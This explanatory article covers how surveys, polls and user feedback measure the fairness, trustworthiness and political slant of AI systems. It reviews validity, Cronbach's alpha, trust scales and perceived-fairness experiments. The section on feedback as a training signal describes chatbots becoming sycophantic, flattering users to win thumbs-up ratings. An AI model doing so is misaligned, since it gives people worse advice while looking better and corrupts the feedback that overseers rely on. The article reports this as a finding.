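# Surveys and User Feedback as Measures of Fairness, Cooperation and Beneficence in AI Systems

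## What questionnaires, polls and feedback can measure

Surveys and user feedback are one way to judge whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system is fair, cooperative or good for the people it affects. Researchers give questionnaires to people who have just received an algorithm's decision. Polling organisations ask samples of the public about AI, and companies place thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside a chatbot's replies. Each method turns opinions into numbers, which may describe the AI system, its effects or only the people who answered. Working out which is a problem of validity, the extent to which a measurement captures what it is meant to capture.

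Social scientists call the target of such a measurement a construct. Researchers can't observe constructs such as intelligence, social class and fairness directly, so they infer them from things they can observe. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) traces many of the harms that critics attribute to algorithms to a mismatch between a construct and the quantity used to measure it. One of its examples is software that picks American patients for extra medical care. The designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs and used the cost of care as a stand-in. But Black and white patients with similar needs had very different past costs because they had different access to care, and only 18% of the patients picked by one such program were Black. A survey answer is also a stand-in and can fail to match its construct in the same way.

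### Fairness, cooperation and beneficence

Fairness can concern an outcome, a procedure or the treatment a person receives. Suppose a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans. Fairness of outcome concerns who gets the money. It could mean that similar applicants get similar answers, or that men and women are approved at the same rate. Fairness of procedure concerns how the bank reaches its decision, for instance whether it uses accurate records and lets applicants appeal. Fairness of treatment concerns respect and honest explanation. A decision can easily be fair in one of these ways and unfair in another. For example, the bank may refuse an applicant courteously and explain the refusal well, but base it on somebody else's credit record. Perceived fairness is how fair people say the system is, and it can differ from the result of a mathematical fairness test. Applicants may still find an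 algorithm unfair even if it approves men and women at the same rate.

Jacobs and Wallach call fairness an essentially contested construct, one with several, sometimes conflicting meanings, and they argue that disputes over fairness formulas are really disputes over values. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) similarly argues that because fairness has several reasonable definitions, it is often unclear what evaluators of generative AI should measure. Survey respondents can also interpret fairness in different ways, so two people who both tick "unfair" may have different grievances.

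Cooperation is joint work towards a shared goal, in which the parties adjust to each other. It is therefore more a property of the interaction than of the machine. A navigation program that follows every command without ever mentioning that the road ahead is closed is obedient but not very cooperative. A researcher could look for cooperation in the joint result, in how the parties act, or in one party's impression of the other, which questionnaires can measure.

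Beneficence means acting for the good of others, and the word covers both good intent and good effect. These can differ, as when a well-meaning friend gives ruinous advice. The gap is wider for AI systems, because philosophers dispute whether they have intentions at all, while users readily rate those intentions. A questionnaire item such as "the assistant has my interests at heart" is about intent. An AI system is beneficent in effect if it leaves the people it affects better off, for example by making users healthier or richer.

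Researchers have given the three qualities unequal attention. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of ethical principles from 257 computing papers. Fairness accounted for 46% of them, while beneficence and six other principles together accounted for about 10%. Cooperation was not among the review's eleven principles. Nearly nine in ten fairness measures concerned the model or its output, and researchers can usually compute such measures without asking people questions.

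### Three instruments and the people who answer

In psychology, a questionnaire is a set of items, which are questions or statements such as "I am confident in the AI". Respondents mark each item on a Likert scale, a numbered range of answers that usually runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researcher averages the answers to several items into one score. The respondents are usually study participants who have used the system, watched it at work or read a description of it.

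An opinion poll asks only a question or two on each topic, but it asks them of a sample that should resemble a whole population. Many people in the sample may never have knowingly used the system in question. User feedback comes from users and often concerns a single reply or product. It includes written reviews, star ratings and thumbs ratings, which are clicks on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button beside an AI response. The company counts whoever responds instead of drawing a sample. A thumbs rating also has no stated question, so a user may click thumbs-up because the reply was correct, kind or quick, or because it took her side.

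### What an answer can be about

A survey respondent might make three different statements about a program that screens job applications. "It treated me fairly" is about the respondent's own experience, "it treats applicants fairly" is about a property of the program, and "it has made hiring fairer" is about the program's consequences.

Self-reports are strongest as evidence of the respondent's own experience, which no one else can observe directly. If an applicant felt humiliated by her rejection letter, no audit of the software can show otherwise. Her report is much weaker evidence about the software itself. She has seen only the decision in her own case, and finding out whether the software rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men requires comparing many decisions. To judge the software's consequences, she would need to know what would have happened without it, both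 to her and to people she has never met.

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, similarly distinguish actual trustworthiness, which is a property of a system, from perceived trustworthiness, which is a user's assessment of that property. They also distinguish trust, an attitude that researchers mostly measure with questionnaires, from reliance, which is behaviour that an observer can record.

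Reports of experience are still good evidence. Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component, such as a dataset or a model, to harm that users later experienced, so researchers need to ask users about that harm.

People misreport even simple facts about themselves, and surveying more people does not correct this. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate this with height, treating each measurement as the true height plus an error. With a good ruler, the errors scatter evenly around zero, so the average of many measurements approaches the truth. On dating websites, the errors do not cancel because men and women both overstate their height, men more often and by more. If the average overstatement is *b*, the average over a million profiles approaches the true average plus *b*. A larger sample reduces the random error but not *b*. Likewise, collecting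 more thumbs ratings does not remove any systematic bias in them.

### Reliability and Cronbach's alpha

A measurement is reliable if it gives consistent results, whether or not it measures the right thing. One way to check is to measure twice. Jacobs and Wallach retell the case of Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher with 26 years' experience. A statistical model of teacher effectiveness gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teachers rarely change that much in a year, so the model was more likely at fault.

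For a questionnaire the usual check needs only one sitting. Cronbach's alpha is an index of how far the items of a scale vary together, that is, whether people who score high on one item also score high on the others. For a scale of *k* items, Widaman and Revelle (2022), in *Thinking thrice about sum scores*, give a formula that amounts to this:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

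The variance of an item measures how widely its answers spread. The covariance of two items measures how much their answers rise and fall together. The variance of the total score is the sum of all the item variances plus twice the sum of the covariances of all pairs of items.

Take three items, each with a variance of 1, and let every pair have a covariance of 0.5. The item variances sum to 3. There are three pairs, which contribute 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3. The total variance is therefore 6, and

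α = 3/2 × (1 − 3/6) = 0.75

*Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* (Tavakol and Dennick, 2011) reports that recommendations for an acceptable alpha vary from 0.70 to 0.95, so this small scale would meet the more lenient ones.

A questionnaire with a high Cronbach's alpha might still be worthless. One reason is that alpha rises with the number of items. For *k* standardised items with an average correlation of *r*, *Cronbach's Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items* gives alpha as kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With *r* at 0.5, three items yield 0.75 and twelve yield 0.92, though the individual items are no better. Tavakol and Dennick warn that an alpha above 0.90 may indicate redundant items, meaning the same question reworded.

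Alpha can also be high when a scale mixes two constructs. Suppose three items concern a chatbot's courtesy and three concern its accuracy, each item has a variance of 1, and the covariances are 0.8 within each group and 0.2 across the groups. The total variance is then 19.2 and alpha is about 0.83. *Development of a Microsoft Excel tool for applying a factor retention criterion* reports a simulation in which most alphas were above 0.80, however weak the links between a scale's dimensions.

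A high Cronbach's alpha shows that survey items vary together, but not why. If everyone who got a loan agrees that the algorithm was fair, accurate and respectful, and everyone who was turned down disagrees on all three counts, alpha will be close to 1. The answers would then reflect who got a loan rather than how fair the algorithm was.

### Kinds of validity

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) describes seven sources of evidence for validity, which has no single measure. Four of them come up constantly with questionnaires.

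Content validity is the extent to which the items cover the whole construct and nothing else. A fairness scale whose items all concern courtesy leaves out outcomes and procedures. Statistical tests cannot detect this gap, so someone who knows the subject has to find it. Wallach and colleagues use the running example of measuring text that demeans social groups. Members of those groups might notice that the definition of demeaning text omits calling disabled people "inspirational".

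Convergent validity is agreement with other validated measures of the same or a similar construct. Agreement proves little when the measures share a fault. In Jacobs and Wallach's example, scores for a defendant's risk of reoffending that use arrests as a proxy for crime will probably agree with one another, but all of them will miss crimes that led to no arrest.

Discriminant validity is evidence that a scale measures something distinct from similar constructs. It is the kind of validity most at risk when people rate AI systems, because people who like a system tend to rate everything about it highly. If scores on a fairness scale closely track general satisfaction, the scale is measuring satisfaction rather than fairness.

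Predictive validity is how well scores on a scale predict something outside the scale that should be related to the construct. For example, trust scores should predict whether people take a system's advice. It matters whether the researcher is predicting stated preferences, which are what people say they prefer, or revealed preferences, which are what their choices show.

A scale can do well on all four counts within each of two groups and still give no basis for comparing them. Comparison requires measurement invariance, which means that the scale has the same meaning in both groups. Researchers test for it in steps. The weakest condition, configural invariance, is that the same items group into the same factors in every group. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* explains that when this condition fails, the groups may be answering about different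 constructs, and researchers cannot compare their scores. Metric invariance also requires each item to contribute to the construct to a similar extent in every group. Scalar invariance, as *Do Cross-Group Differences in Life Satisfaction Reflect Measurement Bias or True Differences* describes it, means that people with the same underlying level of satisfaction give the same answers regardless of group.

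The scalar condition is often the hardest to meet. In *Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education*, the scales met the configural and metric conditions across Turkish-speaking and English-speaking samples but not the scalar condition. If one sample averages 5 on such a scale and the other averages 4, the two groups may differ in attitude or only in how readily they choose high numbers. The same uncertainty applies to any ranking of countries by their citizens' opinion of AI.

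### A trust scale put to the test

Trust is distinct from fairness, cooperation and beneficence but related to them, and its most widely used questionnaire has been tested thoroughly. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the scale in 2000 for automated systems in general. Seven of its 12 items express trust ("I am confident in the system") and five express distrust ("The system is deceptive"). In their data, the two sets of answers were almost perfect opposites, with correlations of about −0.95, so they treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension. AI researchers later adopted the scale, often changed the wording, and rarely checked whether it still worked.

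Scharowski and colleagues did check, in a preregistered online study of 1,485 US residents who remained after careless respondents were removed. They used four videos. In two, a self-driving car either drove safely through a city or approached a crossing, seemingly without slowing for a pedestrian. In the other two, a chatbot either answered simple questions correctly or made mistakes such as saying 50 is bigger than 5,000. Each participant watched one car video and one chatbot video, one showing good behavior and the other bad, and filled in the scale after each.

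As expected, average trust in the chatbot was higher when it answered correctly (4.57 out of 7) than when it did not (2.00). The corresponding averages for the car were 4.10 and 2.06. Distrust showed the opposite pattern. The contrast was crude, though, and a scale that can distinguish a sound chatbot from an absurd one may not detect the difference between two decent ones.

The single dimension fared worse in a confirmatory factor analysis, which compares the correlations a theory implies with those in the data. The team judged the fit using three standard indices, RMSEA and SRMR (lower is better) and CFI (higher is better).

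| Index | Standard for a good fit | One factor | Separate trust and distrust factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| SRMR | 0.08 or less | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| CFI | 0.95 or more | 0.887 | 0.952 |

The one-factor model missed all three standards. The two-factor model met two but missed the third, RMSEA, by a wide margin, so it describes the data better but not very well. Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70, which is strong but much weaker than the near-perfect negative correlation in the original study. Both sets of items were reliable, with alphas of 0.94 and 0.88. Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report two separate scores and never merge them. Someone who has never used a chatbot may feel little trust and little distrust, and researchers could not use a merged score to distinguish that person from someone a chatbot has badly misled.

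They acknowledge that people may be responding partly to the wording of the items, since all the distrust items are worded negatively and all the trust items positively. In reply, they cite theory and the finding that positive emotion correlated at 0.41 with trust but only at −0.17 with distrust. One would not expect that difference if distrust were simply the opposite of trust. The finding supports their case, although a wording effect could produce some of the same pattern.

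A second validation of the same 12 items was more favorable. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports two studies of the full scale, each with 270 participants who read descriptions of systems such as a self-driving car or a virtual assistant. The researchers averaged all the items into one score, obtained an alpha of 0.94 in both studies, and judged the scale valid and reliable. But their factor analysis in the first study produced two factors, so this is a real example of the imaginary scale that had a high alpha but contained two constructs.

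Their evidence on the other kinds of validity is mixed. Trust scores correlated with a general tendency to trust machines, as the researchers had predicted. The researchers also expected a correlation with the tendency to trust other people, but they did not find one for most of the systems. Statistical models that included the trust score explained more than 70% of the variation in people's intention to use the systems. But that intention was a stated preference, measured by questionnaire items that participants answered right after the trust items. Recording what people did with a working system would have been a harder test.

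A scale validated in one context may not be valid in another. In *On a Scale of 1 to 5*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues tested a previously validated AI literacy questionnaire on 122 Americans and discarded it after finding low correlations in 47 of its 66 pairs of items. A fairness scale they adapted from workplace research remained adequately reliable, but its items no longer separated into distinct dimensions. Wallach and colleagues argue that researchers must re-examine validity whenever they use an instrument in a new context.

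### Errors that respondents bring with them

Some people agree with almost any statement, a habit psychologists call acquiescence. If every item on a scale is favourable to the system, this habit will look like approval. The usual remedy is to mix in unfavourable statements, but this introduces the same wording problem that affects the trust scale.

Social desirability is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. Some people overstate their height on dating profiles, for example, and someone who benefits from a biased algorithm may be reluctant to tell a researcher that it is fair. A halo effect occurs when one strong impression influences a respondent's other judgements, as when users rate a chatbot as honest because its prose is fluent. Self-selection affects reviews and thumbs ratings most. People who are delighted or furious tend to respond, and those who quietly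 gave up on a product are missing from the data.

Politeness towards the computer can also distort ratings. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are people polite to computers?*, began with the observation that people give kinder answers to an interviewer who asks about himself than to a third party. In their first study, 30 people did a task with a computer and then rated its performance, answering on that computer, on an identical one or on paper. Those who answered on the same computer rated it more highly. The finding became a foundation of the theory that people apply social rules to machines.

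People may no longer go easy on a desktop computer that asks them to rate it. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, which describes itself as the first direct replication, found no such politeness and suggests that the effect occurs only while a technology is new. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* mentions the failed replication but expects the effect to hold for chatbots, which are still new and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer did. That expectation is not a finding, so it remains open whether people go easy on a chatbot that asks them to rate it.

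### Feedback as a training signal

Developers also use feedback to change the systems that people rate. They train a preference model to predict which responses people will prefer, then adjust the AI system so that its responses score higher on that model. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. This kind of training can make a system sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters users regardless of merit. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, training on their ratings will produce more of it, and ratings will rise even though the advice is getting worse.

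## Asking people whether a decision algorithm is fair

Most research on perceived fairness concerns algorithms that help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or bail. Some raters have just received a decision, real or simulated, while others are onlookers who have read a description. People who received a decision know and care about their own result, while onlookers have nothing at stake but may know more about how the algorithm treats different groups.

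### Questions borrowed from the workplace

Psychologists were studying fairness at work, which they call organisational justice, long before employers used algorithms. In 2001 the psychologist Jason Colquitt published a questionnaire that many others adopted. It covers distributive fairness (fairness of outcome), procedural fairness, and fairness of treatment, which it divides into interpersonal fairness (respect) and informational fairness (explanation).

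Researchers adapt these questions mostly by replacing the manager or the company with the algorithm. Tolsdorf and colleagues wrote ten such items about chatbots, including "Outcomes generated by AI chatbots are polite and respectful" and "Explanations provided about outcomes generated by AI chatbots are thorough".

The substitution can change what an item measures. An employee who rates her company's procedures has usually seen some of them, such as an appraisal meeting or an appeal, but a chatbot user sees only the reply. Eight of the ten chatbot items begin with the word "Outcomes", even the one about accurate information, which in a workplace would be a question about procedure. This may be why the separate dimensions disappeared when the team tested the scale. Tolsdorf and colleagues suspect that the same thing happened when other researchers adapted these questions.

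A review of 43 earlier studies of perceived fairness found that 19 measured it with a single item. With only one item, someone who thinks that a bank used a sound procedure but reached the wrong result has to combine both opinions in one number. Only 15 of the studies reused or adapted existing questions, and 12 of those drew on organisational justice. Only one study validated its measure, and only partially. The unvalidated measures may still be good, but when two studies disagree, it is hard to know whether people's opinions differed or only the questions did.

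Researchers have not settled on what the dimensions of fairness should be. Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, built a framework for algorithms from the procedural part of justice theory. Mishra and Khazanchi (2025), in *Perceived Fairness and the Machine Learning Development Process*, combined justice theory with focus groups of nine software developers and chose transparency, accountability and representativeness, meaning how well the data reflect the population. Their list leans towards things a developer can inspect, such as whether each step of the process is traceable, and an applicant would struggle to rate most of them. They have not yet turned the list into a questionnaire.

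### Fairness as one item among eight

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, mostly produce text rather than decisions about people. *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, by Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues, presents a recent scale for LLMs, PT-LLM-8, that treats fairness as one part of trustworthiness. The scale has one item for each of eight qualities: truthfulness, privacy, fairness, safety, robustness, transparency, accountability and compliance with the law. Users rate the LLM they use most from 0 to 10 on each item. The fairness item reads "I trust my primary LLM will provide unbiased and fair responses".

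The team tested the scale on 752 people in the United Kingdom. Cronbach's alpha was 0.90, and the eight items formed a single factor. The scale also met the conditions for comparing men with women. It seems to be a sound measure of general confidence in an LLM.

The questionnaire is less useful for measuring fairness. The fairness item correlated at 0.67 with the item on factual accuracy and at 0.64 with the item on keeping personal data secure. Unbiased answers and secure data storage have no obvious connection, and users can't observe either very well. A general liking for the product probably explains part of the correlation. Yankouskaya and colleagues recommend using the total score and treating single items as a supplement, to be interpreted with caution, because the items share so much of their variance.

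The qualities come from TrustLLM, a framework that computer scientists had already used to test 16 models on more than 30 datasets. The team compared scores with personality, self-rated skill and patterns of use. Among four predictors related to use, the strongest was how much people said the LLM helped them in their personal lives. The team did not check whether users of less biased models gave higher fairness ratings, though in principle they could have. The sample left out people who neither used an LLM often nor relied on one, so it would miss anyone who had given up on chatbots because they seemed biased.

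### People who receive the decision

People may rate an algorithm as fairer when it decides in their favour. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) tested this in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, using workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. The site awards some workers a "Master" qualification, which gives them access to tasks that often pay better. The researchers told 590 American workers that the site was trying out a new algorithm for awarding the qualification, and analysed the answers of the 579 who passed an attention check.

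Each worker read an account of how the algorithm was built and saw a table of its error rates by gender, age and race. In one version, the rates were nearly equal, at a little over 6% for every group. In the other, the algorithm made errors for 2.6% of men and 10.7% of women, and for 0.7% of white workers and at least 5.8% of every other racial group listed. Workers had to answer quiz questions about the description correctly before continuing. They then entered their worker ID, supposedly so that the algorithm could assess their record, and learned whether they had passed. The researchers actually assigned passes and fails at random.

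The workers then rated six statements from 1 to 7, such as "the process described is fair" and "the process described will make mistakes". The six items had an alpha of 0.91. Workers who failed gave average ratings 1.03 points lower than those who passed (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25). The unequal error rates lowered ratings by only 0.40 points (interval 0.18 to 0.62).

In Wang and colleagues' regression model, a biased algorithm can receive a higher rating than one that treats all groups alike. Among workers who expected to pass, the model predicts a rating of about 4.5 from one who passes and has seen that the algorithm is biased, and about 3.9 from one who fails and has seen that the algorithm treats all groups alike.

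Because the results were random, the one-point gap cannot reflect a real difference in fairness. But the workers did not know the results were random, and some may have reasoned sensibly, since a worker with an excellent record who fails has grounds for thinking that the algorithm makes mistakes. Two of the six items also concern the quality of the decisions more than their fairness, which is a problem of content validity. Still, failing lowered ratings even among workers who had expected to fail, and they had much less reason to suspect an error.

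The ratio between the two effects may not hold beyond the one table of errors and the one reward that the researchers chose. A wider disparity or a less valuable qualification might have changed which effect was larger.

They also varied how the algorithm was made and used, including who designed it, how much the company disclosed and whether staff reviewed its decisions. None of these factors had a significant effect on average, and together they explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings, but they did change how workers reacted to bias. Unequal error rates lowered ratings by about one point more when an outside company had built the algorithm than when the site's own staff had, and by about half a point more when the company published details of the algorithm. A company that discloses more may therefore get lower fairness ratings than a competitor that discloses less, even if their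 algorithms are equally biased.

Wang and colleagues warn that anyone who judges fairness by user feedback should account for this outcome-favourability effect. The effect is especially serious when an organisation surveys only the people it has accepted. A bank that asks its borrowers whether its loan algorithm is fair will not hear from anyone the algorithm turned down. Something similar could happen with chatbots if users experience agreement as a favourable outcome and call a flattering reply fair.

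### Separating the outcome from the procedure

One possible remedy is to ask about the outcome and the procedure separately, as Colquitt's questionnaire does. Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025) did this in *AI Resource Allocation* with 929 adults in Germany. Each participant considered four imaginary scenarios in which an AI system allocated work tasks, working-time arrangements, garden plots and kindergarten places. Participants stated their preferences, waited while the system supposedly collected other people's answers, and received a decision. The researchers gave each participant the preferred option in two randomly chosen scenarios and something else in the other two.

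Getting the preferred option raised participants' ratings of distributive fairness by 1.44 points on a five-point scale, and their ratings of procedural fairness by 0.83. The rise in distributive ratings is not necessarily a bias, because someone who asked for one garden plot and got another has learned something relevant about the outcome, although she still does not know whether the person who got the plot she wanted had a better claim. The rise in procedural ratings is harder to justify, because participants had the same information about the procedure whether or not they got their preferred option. Asking specifically about procedure reduced the influence of the outcome by roughly two-fifths but did not remove it.

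Esch and colleagues also varied how much participants learned about the system. Some saw no explanation, some saw a short list of the factors it considered, and some saw a technical account with a diagram of a neural network and a table of other people's preferences. The team expected the short list to earn the highest ratings, but found strong evidence that the amount of explanation had no overall effect on ratings of either kind of fairness. Explanations also did not soften the reaction to a bad result. However, participants knew that the scenarios were hypothetical, and people who had actually lost a kindergarten place might read an explanation more closely.

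*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) found that explanations did help, by raising perceived informational fairness. The chance to contest a decision raised perceived procedural fairness, while human oversight had no detectable effect. Both kinds of perceived fairness contributed to people's overall judgement.

The two sets of results are compatible because Esch and colleagues did not measure informational fairness, which one would most expect an explanation to affect, and did not vary whether participants could appeal. A good explanation may persuade people that the organisation has informed them properly without persuading them that its procedure is fair. Fairness ratings also depend on the decision's outcome, which influenced them more than the style of explanation did in an earlier comparison of five styles, described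 by Rasel, Amlan and colleagues (2025) in *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*.

### Unequal groups and a common threshold

Onlookers have no result of their own to sway them, but their judgment depends on which figures the researcher shows them. An algorithm can look fair by one figure and unfair by another, and this often happens when two groups differ in their underlying risk.

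Suppose a court detains every defendant whose risk of reoffending is 30% or more. It judges 100 defendants from group A and 100 from group B, and its risk estimates are accurate. In each group, some defendants have a 10% risk and the rest have a 50% risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with a 10% risk | 60 | 80 |
| Defendants with a 50% risk | 40 | 20 |
| Defendants the court detains | 40 | 20 |
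| Defendants who would not reoffend | 74 | 82 |
| Detained defendants who would not reoffend | 20 | 10 |

People with the same risk always get the same decision, but the court detains twice as many people from group A as from group B. It also detains 27% of the people in group A who would not reoffend (20 of 74), compared with 12% in group B (10 of 82). To detain 30 people from each group, the court would have to release ten people from group A with a 50% risk and detain ten from group B with a 10% risk.

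Researchers call this the problem of infra-marginality. The margin is the threshold, and a group's detention rate or error rate depends on all its members, including those far from the threshold. Two groups can therefore have different rates even if the court applies the same standard to both.

The example assumes that the difference in risk is real. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with this assumption through data from COMPAS, a risk-scoring program used in American courts. In those data, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants. If police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, part of that gap reflects policing rather than crime, and applying the same risk threshold to everyone would carry that injustice into bail decisions.

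Tong and colleagues examined how such differences affect fairness ratings. Their participants read about an AI system that detects cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". In one question, a model trained only on Race A is accurate 88% of the time, and a model trained only on Race B is accurate 78% of the time. There are three times as much data for Race A. Participants rated the fairness of three possible final systems from 1 to 7:

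- a system with 88% accuracy for both races;
- a system with 83% accuracy for both;
- a system with 88% accuracy for Race A and 78% for Race B.

Across 28 questions, the researchers varied the accuracy of the separate models and the amount of data for each race. When the separate models were equally accurate, or participants had no information about them, participants preferred systems that were equally accurate for both races. When the separate models differed in accuracy by ten percentage points, the system that kept the difference received the highest average rating. Its lead was clear over the system that gave both races the average accuracy, but less certain over the system that gave both the higher accuracy.

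It is puzzling that leaving the gap in place had that lead, since raising Race B from 78% to 88% harms nobody. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants used the separate models as a reference point and judged each system by how far it departed from them. Participants may also have doubted that a system could reach 88% for Race B when a model trained on that group reached only 78%, and so rated how realistic the option was.

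The amount of data mattered too. When Race A had both more data and higher accuracy, participants had no significant preference among the three systems. When Race A had more data but lower accuracy, participants were more inclined to accept the gap, which a shortage of data could not explain. They seem to have considered the cause of the disparity, which a simple comparison of error rates leaves out.

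The sample was small and unusual. The researchers recruited through computer science mailing lists, graduate residences and data science groups on LinkedIn. Of the 380 people who began, 186 did not finish, and the researchers excluded more than half of the rest for answering too quickly, too uniformly or inconsistently. That left 85, most of whom rated their knowledge of machine learning as above average. The experiment also used differences in accuracy in place of differences in risk, and the two can affect a group in opposite ways. Lower accuracy in detecting cancer harms a group, while a lower detention rate benefits it. The ratings are therefore only indirect evidence about how people would judge the court in the example.

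### Hiring and bail algorithms that favour a group

Some scholars argue that equal treatment is not enough in an unjust society and that algorithms should favour groups that have suffered discrimination. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) asked 1,193 US residents about this idea in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*. About half read about a program that helps companies decide whom to interview, and the rest read about one that helps courts decide on bail.

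Participants read one of four descriptions of a program. The "affirmative" program was more likely to recommend members of historically marginalised groups than other people with similar qualifications or criminal records. The "discriminatory" program favoured historically privileged groups in the same way. The "fair" program treated similar people alike, and the control description gave no information about groups. The descriptions did not use the words "affirmative" or "discriminatory" or name any group.

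In both fields, participants rated the fair program fairest, ahead of the control version. In hiring, they rated the affirmative program third and the discriminatory one last, but in bail decisions they rated these two about equally low. Lima and colleagues chose bail partly because defendants do not compete for a limited number of places, and few people would think of affirmative action there.

Participants disagreed mainly about the affirmative programs. In hiring, more liberal participants trusted and supported the affirmative program more, but political views made no difference to ratings of the fair program. In bail decisions, non-white participants rated the affirmative program as fairer than white participants did. The researchers attribute these disagreements to different beliefs about who is marginalised. For example, liberals were more likely to name racial minorities, and white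 participants in the bail study were less likely to do so. Someone who believes that no group is at a disadvantage will see an affirmative program as favouritism. The evidence is consistent with this explanation, but it is correlational.

The team expected people to judge affirmative programs more favorably if they first thought about injustice in the field as a whole. Some participants therefore began by rating how fair hiring or bail decisions are in their country. Others gave this rating after reading two paragraphs about how these decisions have long disadvantaged some groups. The rest judged the algorithm without either step.

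Neither rating the field first nor reading about injustice significantly changed people's opinions of any of the programs. The samples were large enough to reveal a modest effect but could have missed a small one. In the hiring study, the participants who read about injustice were recruited a week after the others, which weakens that comparison, but the bail study did not have this flaw and gave the same result. Opinions about affirmative algorithms apparently rest on convictions that a short text does not shift. It is mildly reassuring for survey designers that a preliminary question about the field did not noticeably distort later answers.

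Lima and colleagues stated each program's preference outright because they did not want to rely on participants' ability to estimate its effects on different groups. Their results therefore concern favouritism that people know about. The popular "fair" program treats similar people alike, as the court in the numerical example does. Nobody told participants that such a court may detain one group at twice the rate of another, and some might have changed their rating if they had known.

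### Perceived fairness and formal fairness

Researchers disagree about how much weight such ratings deserve. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) contrasts perceived fairness with formal fairness, a mathematical property of an algorithm's output such as equal error rates across groups. It argues that fairness is fundamentally a human judgement. If the people affected by a system find it unjust, they will not trust it, accept it or see it as legitimate, even if it meets every formal criterion. Formal criteria also tend to leave out respectful treatment, adequate explanation and the right to contest a decision.

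The argument for asking people can also start from consent. The court in the example cannot both apply one threshold and detain equal shares of each group. Choosing between them is a moral decision that calculation cannot settle, and the people who live under the court's decisions have a claim to take part in it. On this view, surveying them is a way to consult them as well as to measure their opinions.

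The main objection is that people cannot report discrimination they do not see. Suppose a hiring program rejects 60% of qualified women and 50% of equally qualified men. Applicants know only their own results, and rejection lowers a person's fairness rating by about one point, as it did in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. The women's average rating will be only about 0.1 points lower than the men's. If ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as in that experiment, a researcher would need more than 3,000 women and as many men for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. With the company's records, the researcher would need fewer than 400 of each to detect the difference in rejection rates. The company could also raise both groups' average ratings by accepting more women and men, without closing the gap between the groups.

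Defenders of perceived fairness can reply that respondents lack information rather than moral sense. When Wang and colleagues showed workers that an algorithm was biased, ratings fell, though less than after a personal failure. Lima and colleagues found that people of all political leanings condemned a program once they knew that it favoured the privileged. An organisation could therefore audit its algorithm, publish the results and only then ask people what they think. The survey would not be needed to detect bias, because the audit would already have checked for it.

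Critics can reasonably reply that even informed opinions depend on how the information is presented, often by the organisation under scrutiny. In the cancer experiment by Tong and colleagues, participants disapproved of a gap in accuracy between the races when the separate models had performed equally well, but preferred such a gap when the separate models had differed in performance. A company could therefore choose background figures that make its own disparities look natural. Also, if an algorithm serves most people well and a minority badly, a high average rating may consist largely of approval from the people who benefit, which cannot substitute for the minority's consent.

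Lindermayr and colleagues would require a fair system to pass a formal check of every stage of the algorithm and to be accepted by the people subject to its decisions. Their framework is at an early stage, and they have not yet tested it. An advantage of requiring both is that a system that fails the audit or the survey can't make up for it by doing well on the other.

It leaves open what to do when an audit and the applicants disagree. If an audit finds discrimination, applicants' satisfaction does not excuse it. The harder case is when an audit finds nothing wrong and applicants still call the program unfair. They may have a mistaken idea of how it works, which Lindermayr and colleagues expect to be common because people judge a system by their own, often incomplete, picture of it. But they may also have noticed something the audit did not cover, such as the lack of any way to correct an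 error. A low score on a fairness scale can't distinguish these explanations, so researchers have to ask people what they think the program does and what they object to. Lindermayr and colleagues plan to do so in interviews with groups such as applicants and caseworkers.

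## Survey respondents as judges of political even-handedness

Political neutrality is harder to audit than hiring, where a company's records can show whether its program rejects women more often than equally qualified men. A researcher can check the facts in a chatbot's answer about whether the United States should abolish the death penalty, but there is no agreed standard for how much space the answer should give to deterrence, wrongful executions or victims' families. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall therefore had members of the public judge whether answers were slanted.

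### From comparisons to a slant score

The researchers asked 24 LLMs from eight companies 30 political questions on topics such as gun control, tariffs and school vouchers. They showed the answers, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations in total, or 18 per person.

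Respondents compared two answers at a time. They said whether one was more biased, both were biased or neither was, and then gave the direction of any bias, as Grimmer described in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*. The researchers averaged these judgments into a slant score for each model. A negative score means that, on average, respondents saw a lean towards Democrats.

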